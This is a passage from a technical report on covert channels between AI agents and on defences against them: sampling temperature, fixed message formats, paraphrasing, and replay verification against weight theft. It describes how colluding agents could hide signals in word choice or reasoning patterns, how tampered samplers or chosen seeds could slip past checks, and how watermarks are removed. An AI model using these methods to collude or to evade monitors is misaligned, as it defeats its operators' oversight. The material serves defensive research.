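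Lower temperatures don't always make a watermark more harmful. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), a model trained to predict human preferences scored marked text lower than unmarked text, but the gap shrank as the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.2. This is consistent with the watermark changing fewer tokens, which would also make it harder to detect.

Raising the temperature to strengthen a watermark also has drawbacks. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested models that rewrite existing code to add a watermark. At a temperature of 1.4, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced working code only 71% of the time, and the watermark was detectable in 29% of the working programs.

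### Starving a tampered sampler

A sender who replaces the sampler's random numbers can hide no more bits than the sampling entropy. For 100 tokens from the two-token source, the limit is 47 bits at a temperature of 1, 9.5 bits at 0.5 and 0.2 bits at 0.25. Agreeing on one of eight prices takes 3 bits, which would require about 1,400 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.

As the temperature falls, the watermark becomes unreliable before the covert channel closes. At a temperature of 0.5, 100 tokens still have enough entropy to encode three choices among eight prices, but no distortion-free watermark could be detected in more than 13% of such texts. An operator who lowers the temperature only moderately may therefore lose the watermark without preventing collusion.

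A sender who controls the sampling code can also ignore the temperature setting, so the operator has to check the output. At a temperature of 0.25, only one in 66 texts of 100 tokens from this source should contain the unlikely token. If the sender samples at a temperature of 1 instead, a text of that length will contain it about ten times.

### A secret that survives at temperature zero

Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect on a model whose own probabilities depend on a secret. Suppose an agent knows whether its client would accept a high price, and the monitor considers yes and no equally likely. If the client would accept, the model ends its message with "Regards" with probability 0.6 and "Sincerely" with probability 0.4. If the client would not, the probabilities are reversed. The recipient knows this code.

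| Temperature | Sign-off matches the secret | Sampling entropy | Covert information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.89 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 0.25 | 84% | 0.65 bits | 0.35 bits |
| 0 | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The monitor expects each sign-off half of the time at every temperature, so the observer's entropy is always 1 bit. This bit is the sum of the sampling entropy and the covert information, so lowering the temperature increases the covert information by as much as it reduces the sampling entropy. Random sampling adds noise to the agent's signal. At temperature zero there is no noise, and the recipient learns the answer with certainty.

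With three such choices in a message, the agent could convey one of eight prices. The dependence could come from training or from an instruction in the agent's context. An auditor who ran the agent repeatedly with the same context would not detect this dependence, because the message would be the same every time.

A better test is to change the confidential information, keep everything else the same and compare the messages. The results are easier to interpret at temperature zero, because random sampling no longer explains a difference in wording. A difference could still occur without a covert channel, since any change in the context can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. A consistent relationship between the secret and the wording is stronger evidence of a covert channel than a single difference.

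### Limits in practice

Operators can't always choose the temperature, because some recent Claude and Gemini models reject or ignore the setting. Anyone who serves an open-weight model can set it, but an agent that can run code or call another model may be able to generate text to which the operator's temperature setting doesn't apply.

Many systems already use fairly low temperatures. Chen and colleagues report that developers recommend 0.6 for Qwen3 and Llama 3 models and 0.7 for Qwen2.5, and that tool-using agents and code generators commonly use lower temperatures for consistency. An operator should check the existing setting before counting on a strong watermark or a large reduction in entropy.

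Numerical noise can also vary the output at temperature zero. With the 80 different texts that Thinking Machines got, the entropy of an entire reply is at most log₂ 80, or 6.3 bits. This is too little for a watermark with a one-in-a-million false-positive rate, but because of the noise, an unexpected word does not prove tampering.

The loss of variety matters more for some tasks than for others. Generating several ideas, or several attempts at a hard problem, helps little if they are all the same. Repetition also makes a story or a long report worse. A low temperature may do no harm when writing code or extracting data, where one good answer is enough.

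### Fixed message formats

Replacing free text with a form restricts choice more than lowering the temperature does. If the form allows only N possible messages, each message can carry at most log₂ N bits, whatever the temperature and whatever the sender knows. Unlike temperature, the form directly limits the observer's entropy.

For example, an agent that reports stock levels could choose one of 50 product codes, one of ten quantity bands, and yes or no for reordering. There are 1,000 possible messages, so each message can carry just under 10 bits. By comparison, 200 tokens of free text can carry 100 bits at half a bit per token.

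The format has to fix every detail that the recipient can see. If three labelled fields can appear in any order, the six possible arrangements add 2.6 bits, and optional spaces or a comment box would add more. Ordinary software should therefore take the values from the model and write every message in the same way. The agent could still signal through the timing or number of its messages unless the operator fixes those as well.

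A form fixes the wording, but the agent still chooses the content. Ten bits are still enough to signal three choices among eight prices, if the agent is willing to report false values. The operator can prevent most of this by checking each field against a record. If the other agent asked about a particular product, and the stock database determines the quantity and the need to reorder, only one message is correct and the operator can detect any other. Fields that call for judgement are harder to check. A confidence score from 1 to 10 can carry 3.3 bits, and the operator may have no way to tell whether the agent reported it honestly.

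Such short messages can't hold a reliable distortion-free watermark either, so the operator would have to log their origin.

### When a lower temperature is worth it

The case for a low temperature is strongest when somebody might tamper with the sampler to send out a large amount of data. Sending a 10-kilobyte document would take about 170,000 tokens from the two-token source at a temperature of 1, but 37 million at 0.25. A low temperature also has little downside for internal messages that need neither variety nor a watermark.

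A low temperature is a poor defence against agents that share a code and need to send only a few bits. A fixed format with checked fields is better for routine messages between them. The operator can add a low temperature for any remaining free text, provided they also test whether the wording depends on secrets. For text that people outside the system will read, a low temperature may remove the watermark that a provider needs to meet its legal duties. Before lowering the temperature, the provider should measure watermark detection on its own model at the intended temperature, text length and false-positive rate.

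## Paraphrasing messages

An operator who has to allow free text between agents can have a trusted model paraphrase each message before the recipient sees it. Paraphrasing disrupts codes that depend on wording, but it has to preserve the content, so information hidden in the choice of content can remain. It also weakens or destroys most watermarks.

### Rewriting as a noisy channel

Let M be the hidden message, X the sender's text and Y the paraphrase. The paraphraser sees X but not M, and its random choices are independent of M. The data-processing inequality then gives

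I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

Someone who has only Y can't know more about M than someone who has both X and Y. Because Y depends on M only through X, someone with both texts knows no more about M than someone with X alone.

The inequality rules out a gain in information but doesn't guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent opens with "Hello" for no and "Good morning" for yes, and the paraphraser always changes these to "Hi" and "Good day". A recipient who knows the substitutions still learns the answer. To remove information, the paraphraser has to turn different inputs into the same output or make random choices. If it opens every message with "Hello", the greeting no longer carries any information. If it leaves half of the greetings alone and replaces each of the others with one of the two at random, the recipient reads the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Each greeting then carries 1 − H(0.25) ≈ 0.19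 bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p.

An ideal paraphraser would extract the content C and write a new text from that alone. The inequality would then give

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; C) ≤ H(C)

Paraphrasing a message lowers the covert channel's maximum capacity from the observer's entropy of the whole text to the observer's entropy of its content. In the spoken stories that Sivan and Tsodyks analysed, content accounted for about half of the 40 bits in an average clause. The content of agents' routine messages probably has much less entropy, but signalling a choice among eight prices takes only 3 bits.

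### The experiments of 2023

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested this defence in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Roger and Greenblatt were concerned that a model could encode some of its steps in innocent-looking phrases and use them later in the same answer.

To show that a model could learn this, they trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political opinions that matched the user's. The user's biography revealed their politics only indirectly, by mentioning a president the user had liked or disliked at a certain age. Without intermediate reasoning, the model matched the user's views 54% of the time. When it learned to open with one of 18 stock sentences, each standing for an election year, it matched them 80% of the time. Randomly chosen openings didn't help. Two of the six training runs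 failed to learn the code accurately. Earlier research had found no sign that models of the time used such codes unprompted.

The main experiment measured how much hidden information survives rewriting. The sending model received a question and a random string of bits to hide in its answer, a paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. The questions were 256 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 254 algebra problems from AQUA-RAT. Roger and Greenblatt tried six hiding schemes. Two were adapted from green-list watermarks and ran on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while the other four relied on instructions given to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the paraphraser because they reasoned that a weaker model can rewrite a stronger model's text without being able to read and preserve its code.

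If the decoder recovers all n bits in a fraction f of answers, and its output is otherwise random, the capacity per answer is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

A decoder that recovers a four-bit message half of the time gets about 1.05 bits per answer. One that succeeds once in 16 attempts gets no information, because random guessing does equally well. The formula underestimates the capacity if the decoder's wrong guesses are partly right.

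Some schemes carried several bits per answer without noticeably harming quality. After paraphrasing, capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that harmed the answers most still carried more than 1 bit per answer.

At four characters per token, 3 bits per kilobyte is 0.012 bits per token. At that rate, sending a 10-kilobyte document would take about 27 megabytes of cover text, and sending a 128-bit encryption key would take 43 kilobytes. A choice among eight prices would still fit in one kilobyte, so the defence works much better against large transfers than against collusion.

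Rewriting reduced performance on AlpacaEval by 8%, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the answer to a reference answer. On the algebra problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewrites kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers. At October 2023 prices, rewriting GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5-Turbo added about 5% to the cost and 50% to the delay.

The study also explains why large payloads can leak through a paraphraser that usually catches them. Suppose the recipient and the paraphraser each spot a hidden string of n bits with probability q, independently of each other. The recipient then gets about nq(1 − q) bits on average, which is 2.7 bits when n = 30 and q = 0.9. In another test, a second model penalised answers that looked suspicious, but a sender that screened its own answers first still got 2 bits through on average.

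The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte applies to these six schemes and is not a limit on what a model could hide. The programs probably hid messages better than 2023 models could have on their own, but advanced models may find subtler codes than human programmers do. The experiment also excluded schemes designed to exploit weaknesses in the paraphraser, for example by overriding its instructions.

A weak paraphraser can fail to remove a hidden message even when it flags the choices that may encode it. It may be unable to replace an unusual example with an equally good one, or to tell whether two steps in a program can be swapped. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising text that is hard to rewrite and favouring standard examples and code conventions.

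### Signals in the pattern of reasoning

A paraphraser that keeps the meaning of each reasoning step also keeps its type. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) tested whether the pattern of step types could carry a message. The sending model rewrote its reasoning so that each step either used an agreed type of reasoning or didn't, which encoded one bit per step and about 4 to 6 bits per answer. For comparison, the same model hid bits by including or avoiding certain key phrases.

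The experiments used four open-weight models on mathematics problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The table gives the share of messages that the recipient recovered without error. The last column shows the results when the paraphraser was told which type of reasoning to remove.

| Model | Maths, key phrases | Maths, reasoning pattern | Science, key phrases | Science, reasoning pattern | Science, pattern, informed paraphraser |
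|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.8% | 53.6% | 89.9% | 99.0% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.8% | 85.6% | 84.8% | 89.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 11.6% | 30.4% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 20.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43.4% | 66.4% | 76.3% | 89.4% | 19.7% |

The reasoning patterns survived ordinary rewriting better than the key phrases in every test, but the key phrases still survived more than three quarters of the time on the science questions. An operator therefore can't assume that a paraphraser will reduce every wording code to the level measured in 2023. Phrases that signal what a step is doing are part of its meaning, so a faithful rewrite may keep something recognisable in their place.

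Telling the paraphraser what to look for reduced exact recovery by 58 to 72 percentage points, but recovery stayed above the 3% expected from guessing a five-bit message. The recipient misread 27% to 37% of the bits. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, each step still carries between 0.05 and 0.16 bits. A paraphraser that only deletes the pattern would leave more information, about 0.14 bits per step instead of 0.05 at the 37% error rate, because the recipient can trust any instance that remains.

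The informed paraphraser works only if the defender has already identified or guessed the code. Zhou and May tested it against one type of reasoning, on one set of questions, and didn't test whether a monitor could notice the patterns without rewriting anything. Forbidding written reasoning would remove the channel, but it lowered the models' accuracy by 20 to 33 points on the science questions and 28 to 43 on the mathematics.

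### What rewriting does to watermarks

The data-processing inequality applies to a watermark too, with the key in place of the hidden message. A rewrite can't strengthen the link between the text and the key, and usually weakens it. The number of tokens needed to detect a green list grows with the inverse square of its bias. If a paraphraser leaves a quarter of the bias in place, the GPT-2 test that needed 28 tokens for an excess of 4.5 standard deviations would need about 450.

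Early paraphrasing attacks had mixed success because rewrites often kept some original phrases or damaged the text. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked whether any watermark could survive a determined attacker. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without substantially lowering the output's quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits.

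"Watermarks in the Sand" proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge how well a text answers the prompt, up to the quality of the model's own answers. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can turn one good answer into almost any other. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or which watermark the provider uses.

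The proof relies on the detector's low false-positive rate. A detector that rarely flags unmarked text can flag only a small share of the good answers to a prompt, so someone who moves randomly from one good answer to another for long enough will almost certainly end at one the detector doesn't flag.

Zhang and colleagues tested the argument on three watermarks in text from Llama-2-7B. Altering the text lowered the average detection scores from 3.5–8.2 standard deviations to 0.7–1.6, too low to count as evidence of a watermark even at a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4 judged the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals.

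The theorem applies only when its assumptions hold. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging an answer is easier than writing one, so attackers will find quality easier to assess as models improve. This is plausible for a news article but less certain for specialist work that only a few experts can check. The second assumption fails if a prompt has just one good answer, but then the text cannot carry a watermark anyway. Weak watermarks are still useful, for instance to keep generated text out of training data or to trace exact copies.

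To remove a watermark, an attacker can replace an essay with a different one that would earn the same grade. An operator who cleans messages between agents can't do this, because a stock report, for example, must still give the same quantity after rewriting. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a paraphraser can remove every covert signal.

### The newest detection results

Some recent watermarks mark the meaning of sentences instead of individual tokens. *SemField* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A secret key sets a direction in the embedding space. For each sentence, the model writes 64 candidates, and the program keeps the one that best aligns the whole document with this direction. The detector adds up the sentence embeddings and measures how closely the sum aligns with the secret direction.

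The paper compares two versions of its method with 12 other watermarks on 500 news texts. The table gives detection rates for Qwen3-1.7B at a false-positive rate of 1%. The sentence-level test used Pegasus and the first document-level test used Dipper, both specialised rewriting models. A general model with 27 billion parameters did the full rewrite.

| Watermark | Unedited | Rewritten sentence by sentence | Rewritten as a document | Full rewrite by a general model |
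|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.6% | 80.4% | 45.4% | 10.6% |
| Gumbel | 99.8% | 62.4% | 34.0% | 7.4% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 59.2% | 19.2% | 11.2% |
| SemField, two-sided version | 99.6% | 94.6% | 85.8% | 76.0% |

The token watermarks almost disappeared after a full rewrite. Commercial systems face the same problem. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic describes the watermark in Claude's text as a version of SynthID-Text and acknowledges that editing can get around it "to some extent", although light editing probably won't.

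SemField's advantage depends on having candidate sentences that differ in meaning. A choice among 64 candidates uses at most 6 bits per sentence. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 with Llama-3.2-1B increased detection after a full rewrite from 66.4% to 91.8%. But perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another model, rose fivefold, and some sentences became awkward. Gumma and colleagues tested small base models writing English news, so their detection rates may not hold for chat models with less entropy. They leave code and mathematics to later research.

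A 1% false-positive rate is also too high for attribution. When Gumma and colleagues checked texts against 100 different keys, an unrelated key matched about 1% of the time. If a provider gave 100 users their own keys, each text would match about one wrong user's key on average.

Better detectors can recover part of a token watermark after paraphrasing, without changing how the provider marks the text. Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, note that rewriting is uneven, so some passages keep much of their green-list signal. Their detector searches 50-token windows for these passages, then paraphrases the text further and checks whether the pattern persists. On 1,500-token texts, at a 1% false-positive rate, it found 84% of marked texts after one rewrite and 64% after eight, compared with 42% and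 24% for the standard green-token count.

### Why robustness serves both sides

Anything that helps a watermark survive rewriting can also help a covert message survive it. SemField's two-sided version was detectable in 76% of fully rewritten texts at a 1% false-positive rate. If an agent could choose whether to mark each document, and marked half of them, a recipient with the key would learn about half a bit from each rewritten document.

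Longer messages can survive paraphrasing if the sender spreads each bit over more text, which lowers the rate. The simplest method is a repetition code, in which the sender transmits the same bit several times and the recipient takes the majority. For example, the agent with two greetings might have many such two-way choices in a message, and the paraphraser might redraw some of them at random and leave the others unchanged.

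| Choices redrawn | Recipient reads a choice wrongly | Capacity per choice | Copies of a bit for under 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.53 bits | 5 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.19 bits | 19 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.03 bits | about 130 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 bits | no number is enough |

When the paraphraser redraws half of the choices, agreeing on one of eight prices takes 57 choices with this repetition code, up from three without paraphrasing. More efficient codes could approach one bit for every 5.3 choices in long messages. A zero-bit watermark is an extreme case of repetition because the whole text carries a single yes-or-no signal, so it can survive edits that would destroy a longer message in the same text.

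In *STEAD*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much capacity a scheme loses by protecting its message against edits. Their provably secure scheme for a diffusion language model repeats each part of the message at three or more positions that the model fills in at the same step. It carried 33 to 84 bits per 1,000 tokens in text with 4.2 to 7.8 bits of entropy per token, or about 1% of the entropy. The best schemes without protection against edits use nearly all of the entropy. A 2025 scheme that also tolerates some editing carried 14 bits per 1,000 tokens, or 0.4% of the entropy.

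Qi and colleagues still recovered more than 80% of the hidden information after 10% of the words were replaced by synonyms, while schemes without error correction failed almost completely. They didn't test full paraphrases. If the 1% share held for agents with half a bit of entropy per token, a 200-token message would carry about one hidden bit. The true figure would probably be lower, because the scheme can use only positions where no token has a probability above 50%.

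*Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes weak robustness, which covers small local edits, from strong robustness, which covers any rewrite that keeps the meaning, and presents a scheme for each. The weakly robust scheme shifts token probabilities like a watermark and needs about 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 words) to carry 3 bits. Its recovery rate fell quickly once synonyms or paraphrases replaced more than about 5% of the text.

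The strongly robust scheme chooses passages by their embeddings, much as SemField does, but needs about a hundredth as many tokens per bit. It recovered every 3-bit message when a model paraphrased up to half of the passages, although the test covered only 20 texts. When Perry and colleagues paraphrased every passage, the better version of their method preserved 84% to 92% of the bits. A repetition code with five to nine copies of each bit would, by calculation, reduce errors to below 1%.

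A paraphraser therefore defends well against codes in the choice of tokens but poorly against codes in the choice of content. A watermark in the choice of tokens probably won't survive the operator's own paraphraser either, so the provider would have to watermark the text after it has been paraphrased.

### Choosing and checking a paraphraser

The paraphrasing model should have no access to the confidential information the operator wants to protect. If it does, the data-processing inequality no longer applies, because the model could add information that the original message didn't contain. The model should also treat the message only as text to rewrite and ignore any instructions in it.

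Paraphrasing with a different model from the sender reduces the risk that the two share a code, but it doesn't guarantee a better result. When Zhou and May replaced each model's own paraphraser with MiMo-V2.5-Pro, recovery on the mathematics problems fell by 38 points for DeepSeek but rose by 29 for Qwen. An operator should therefore test several candidates on real messages. Roger and Greenblatt's procedure suits this well. It hides random test bits in the messages, rewrites the messages, and measures how many bits a decoder recovers. Operators can also train a paraphraser to reduce the advantage that a hidden code gives its recipient.

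Rewriting a whole document removes more of a signal than rewriting it sentence by sentence, as the watermark results show. The paraphraser should be free to merge, split and reorder sentences when this doesn't change the meaning. In Zhou and May's tests, the paraphraser seldom changed the number of steps, so the recipient could read the bits in sequence. Giving the paraphraser the recipient's question and telling it to keep only what helps answer that question also removes unnecessary content that could carry a signal.

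Extra paraphrasing passes help less than the first. If each pass independently redrew half of the wording choices, the capacity per choice would fall from 1 bit to 0.19 after one pass, 0.05 after two and 0.01 after three. Real passes aren't independent, because a phrase that one paraphraser keeps is likely to survive the next. Mansouri and colleagues found that the standard detector scored a marked text above an unmarked one 74% of the time after one pass and 67% after eight, where chance is 50%. For most messages, one thorough rewrite is a better starting point than several light ones, and each further pass can introduce mistakes.

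An operator can first use an automatic similarity score to check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) used BERTScore, scaled so that unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1. Paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, whereas two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13. Although the paraphrases kept much of the meaning, they reduced detection of the study's watermark to 35% for one model and 57% for another.

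A paraphrase can get a high similarity score and still contain a serious error, since adding the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence but leaves almost all of its words unchanged. A better test is whether the receiving agent can still complete its task. Zhou and May gave models either the original or the rewritten reasoning without the final answer, and accuracy differed by only about 1%. An operator can run the receiving agent on both versions of a sample of messages and compare its actions. Ordinary software can also check that names, quantities and negations match.

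Some material, such as code, account numbers and quotations, has to reach the recipient unchanged. The operator should put these items in separate, checked fields, as in a fixed message format, and use the paraphraser only on the prose around them.

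## Re-running the model to check its output

Paraphrasing can destroy a hidden signal, but it doesn't reveal whether anyone sent one. An operator with a trusted copy of the model can instead use replay verification, which leaves the message unchanged and checks whether the model wrote it. This works because the random seed determines nearly all of an honest model's output, which leaves a tampered sampler little freedom. The check greatly slows the theft of large files, but it is much weaker against short signals and can't detect a model whose own probabilities depend on a secret.

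### How a replay works

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a replay system to catch a compromised server that hides the model's weights in its replies. (The paper has also circulated as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.) The system works as follows:

1. For each request, a trusted machine records the prompt, the reply, the seed, the sampling settings, and the versions of the model and code.
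2. An isolated verification server picks a random share of these records.
3. The server runs a trusted copy of the model over the recorded prompt and reply to get the next-token probabilities at every position.
4. From the recorded seed, it works out which token the sampler should have chosen at each position, and scores how plausible the recorded token is.
5. It flags implausible tokens for the security team to investigate.

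The verification server reads the recorded reply and checks each token given the recorded text before it. It doesn't write a new reply, because one different token would change everything after it. A model can process all positions of an existing text at once, so reading is typically three to ten times as fast as writing.

The scoring method depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, derives a random number from the seed for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's score, and outputs the token with the highest total. (At temperatures other than 1, it first multiplies the random number by the temperature.) This is the rule behind the Gumbel watermark, with the seed in place of the key. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measure how far the recorded token's total falls short of the highest. For the four candidates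 after "So long and thanks for", with the random numbers used earlier to illustrate the Gumbel watermark, the calculation is:

| Token | Model's score | Number from the seed | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | −0.19 | 1.01 | 1.39 |
| the | 0.9 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 0 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 1.79 |
| that | −0.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.65 |

An honest server should output "the". Rounding errors could change the result only if two totals were almost equal. When Karvonen and colleagues generated and checked text from Llama-3.1-8B on the same type of processor, 99.9% of honest tokens had a gap of 0.12 or less. A recorded "that", with a gap of 0.65, would therefore look suspicious, even though it is a possible next word.

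Rinberg and colleagues use the gap to calculate the likelihood that small random errors in the model's scores would have made the sampler pick the recorded token. They have a similar method for samplers that divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token. If the number generated from the seed falls close to the edge of a segment, the neighbouring segment's token is also plausible.

### What a fixed seed leaves open

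In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched when the verifier used the same seed. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. The remaining variation comes from numerical noise, which also produced the 80 different texts about Feynman at temperature 0. To pass the check, a tampered sampler can use only this residual entropy, however much sampling entropy the model has without a fixed seed.

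The amount of noise depends heavily on the system. Rinberg and colleagues requested 1,000 replies to one prompt with the same seed from OpenAI's 4o-mini and arranged them in a tree that branches wherever two replies diverge. About 95% of the points in the tree had one continuation, 5% had two and 0.2% had more. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, where they controlled the load and hardware, 99.8% of the points had one continuation.

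These measurements suggest that if a fraction p of tokens allow a choice among q candidates and the rest allow none, a message can carry at most about p log₂ q hidden bits per token. With two candidates at 2% of positions, the limit is 0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token message.

Rinberg and colleagues prove this bound, plus a small margin, under several conditions. The recipient must not know the seed, and the seed must be longer than the reply. Each token's random number must depend on the tokens before it, and the sender must not have time to search through many possible replies. The proof also assumes that the positions with a choice occur independently, although an attacker might find prompts that produce more of them.

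A second theorem in the paper is supposed to give a stricter limit under stronger conditions, but at the same values its printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token. The formula gives a high capacity because it treats each forced token as a flipped bit, and a recipient who knew that 98% of the bits were flipped could recover most of them by flipping every bit. But a forced token would match the sender's intended bit about half the time, so 0.02 is the better guide.

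### The weight-theft study

Rinberg and colleagues describe weight theft as a game in which a random string of n bits stands for the stolen weights. The attacker controls the server, knows the string and the seed, and writes a reply. A warden, who also knows the seed, can block the reply. If it gets through, an accomplice outside tries to recover all n bits. The accomplice knows the seed in only one of the game's two versions. A defence is secure if it rarely blocks honest replies and keeps the attacker's chance of success close to 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of guessing the string.

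The system's guarantees depend on these assumptions:

- The verification server runs its code correctly.
- The log contains every message exactly as it left the data centre, and nobody can alter it unnoticed.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which records the server will check.
- The verification server doesn't leak the weights itself.
- The attacker can't choose or influence the seeds.

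The study also excludes side channels such as the timing of replies. Control over seeds would be particularly damaging because a server could keep trying new ones until a reply encoded the ten bits it wanted to send. This would take about 1,000 attempts, and the chosen reply would pass the replay perfectly. The operator should therefore generate the seeds on a trusted machine and limit retries.

The experiments used two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, at a temperature of 1 and with at most 500 tokens per answer. At each position, Rinberg and colleagues counted the tokens that the verifier would accept and assumed that an attacker could choose freely among them. For example, a position with four acceptable tokens counts as 2 bits. They didn't build an attack, and real attackers would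 probably achieve less, so the results are upper limits.

The likelihood score was unreliable for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, because about 0.1% of honest tokens received the most suspicious score possible. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also used the token's rank among the model's raw scores. They classed a token with a low likelihood as "suspicious" if it was among the model's top eight, and as "dangerous" otherwise. A choice among eight tokens conveys at most 3 bits, compared with about 17 for a choice from the model's full vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

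This method would limit an attacker to less than 0.5% of the Qwen model's theoretical capacity of 17 bits per token, slowing theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1 terabyte of outgoing text per day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The results were only slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate as 10⁻², but its introduction gives 10⁻² percent, or one token in 10,000. The introduction is correct. The charts plot the rate in percent, and a summary by MATS, a research training programme that some of the team attended, also gives 0.01%. Even at this rate, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain a token that the verifier classed as dangerous. The verifier could also class up to 0.5% of honest tokens as suspicious, which is two or three per reply. An operator should therefore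 look for patterns across many replies before accusing anyone.

The factor of 200 overstates the benefit of replay against a careful attacker, because it is calculated for a server that could otherwise send any token at any position. Text sent that way would be gibberish that a simple filter could catch. An attacker who wants the text to look normal is already limited to the model's sampling entropy. If that entropy is 0.5 bits per token, replay lowers the ceiling by a factor of about six, to 0.086 bits. If it is 2.5 bits per token, the factor is about 29.

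### Stealing weights and sending a signal

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates how much a data centre could leak despite replay verification. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a device that records fingerprints of all traffic in and out, so that inspectors could check compliance with an international agreement on AI. They round the Qwen result up to 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 processors, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to steal a 1-terabyte model in less than three days.

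This is much shorter than Rinberg and colleagues' 200 days because the cluster produces far more text, about 35 trillion tokens or 140 terabytes per day. The estimate also assumes the cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every reply. The table shows results for the same cluster and for a single message at several leakage rates.

| Basis for the ceiling | Bits per token | Hidden bits in 500 tokens | Time to leak 1 terabyte |
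|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling entropy, no replay | 0.5 | 250 | 11 hours |
| Cankaya and colleagues' estimate with replay | 0.1 | 50 | 2.3 days |
| Two choices at 2% of positions | 0.02 | 10 | 12 days |
| Two choices at 0.2% of positions | 0.002 | 1 | 116 days |

Ten bits are enough to communicate three choices among eight prices, though they are useless for stealing a terabyte of data. At 0.02 bits per token, agents could agree on one of eight prices in 150 tokens. To prevent them from doing so in a 500-token message, the residual entropy would have to be below 0.006 bits per token.

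Random checks also favour the defender only when the attacker has to send many messages. If 1% of messages hide data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. At 2 kilobytes per message, a terabyte of text is 500 million messages, so either sample is a tiny share of the traffic. Two colluding agents may need only one message, and an operator who checks 1% of the traffic has a 99% chance of missing it. The operator should therefore replay every message between agents if possible.

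A single message may also contain too little evidence. A sampler that ignores the recorded seed is quick to detect. Karvonen and colleagues could tell text with the wrong seed from honest text almost perfectly after 100 tokens. They also simulated a sampler that picked randomly between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time and otherwise worked normally. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and a mix of processor types, they couldn't detect this fault from the average gap. They could detect it with a score based only on the largest gaps, but the test used 10,000 tokens, or twenty 500-token messages.

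A server can also send signals that a replay of the text won't catch. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a server that pretends to fail partway through a reply. If the reply could have up to 8,000 tokens, the point where it stops can convey about 13 bits. At normal hardware failure rates, a 200,000-processor cluster could hide about 1,000 bits a day this way. They think trying to stop every bit is probably futile, and recommend also checking what the processors are computing.

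### Secrets in the model's own probabilities

Replay verification checks whether the recorded model, prompt and seed produce the recorded text, not whether that text contains a hidden message. For example, an agent might sign off with "Regards" or "Sincerely" depending on whether its client would accept a high price. The trusted copy that runs the replay has the same weights and reads the same context, including the client's answer about the price, so it assigns the same probabilities. The seed then selects the same word, and the message passes.

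The observer's entropy consists of covert information and sampling entropy. Replay removes most of the sampling entropy but leaves the covert information. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their system offers no defence if revealing the weights is "intended behavior of the model". It also offers no defence if the approved model signals any other secret through its choice of words.

Replay can still catch secret-dependent behaviour added without the operator's knowledge. If an attacker alters the weights on the server or inserts an unrecorded instruction into an agent's context, the trusted copy lacks the change and will often predict different tokens. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues reliably detected within 300 tokens that a server was using a compressed, 4-bit version of a model. Replay fails when the behaviour comes from the approved weights or the recorded context.

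The recorded seeds also improve the earlier test, in which an auditor changes only the confidential information to see whether the wording depends on it. If the seed stays the same, random sampling cannot explain a difference in wording, so the test works at any temperature.

### Records, access and cost

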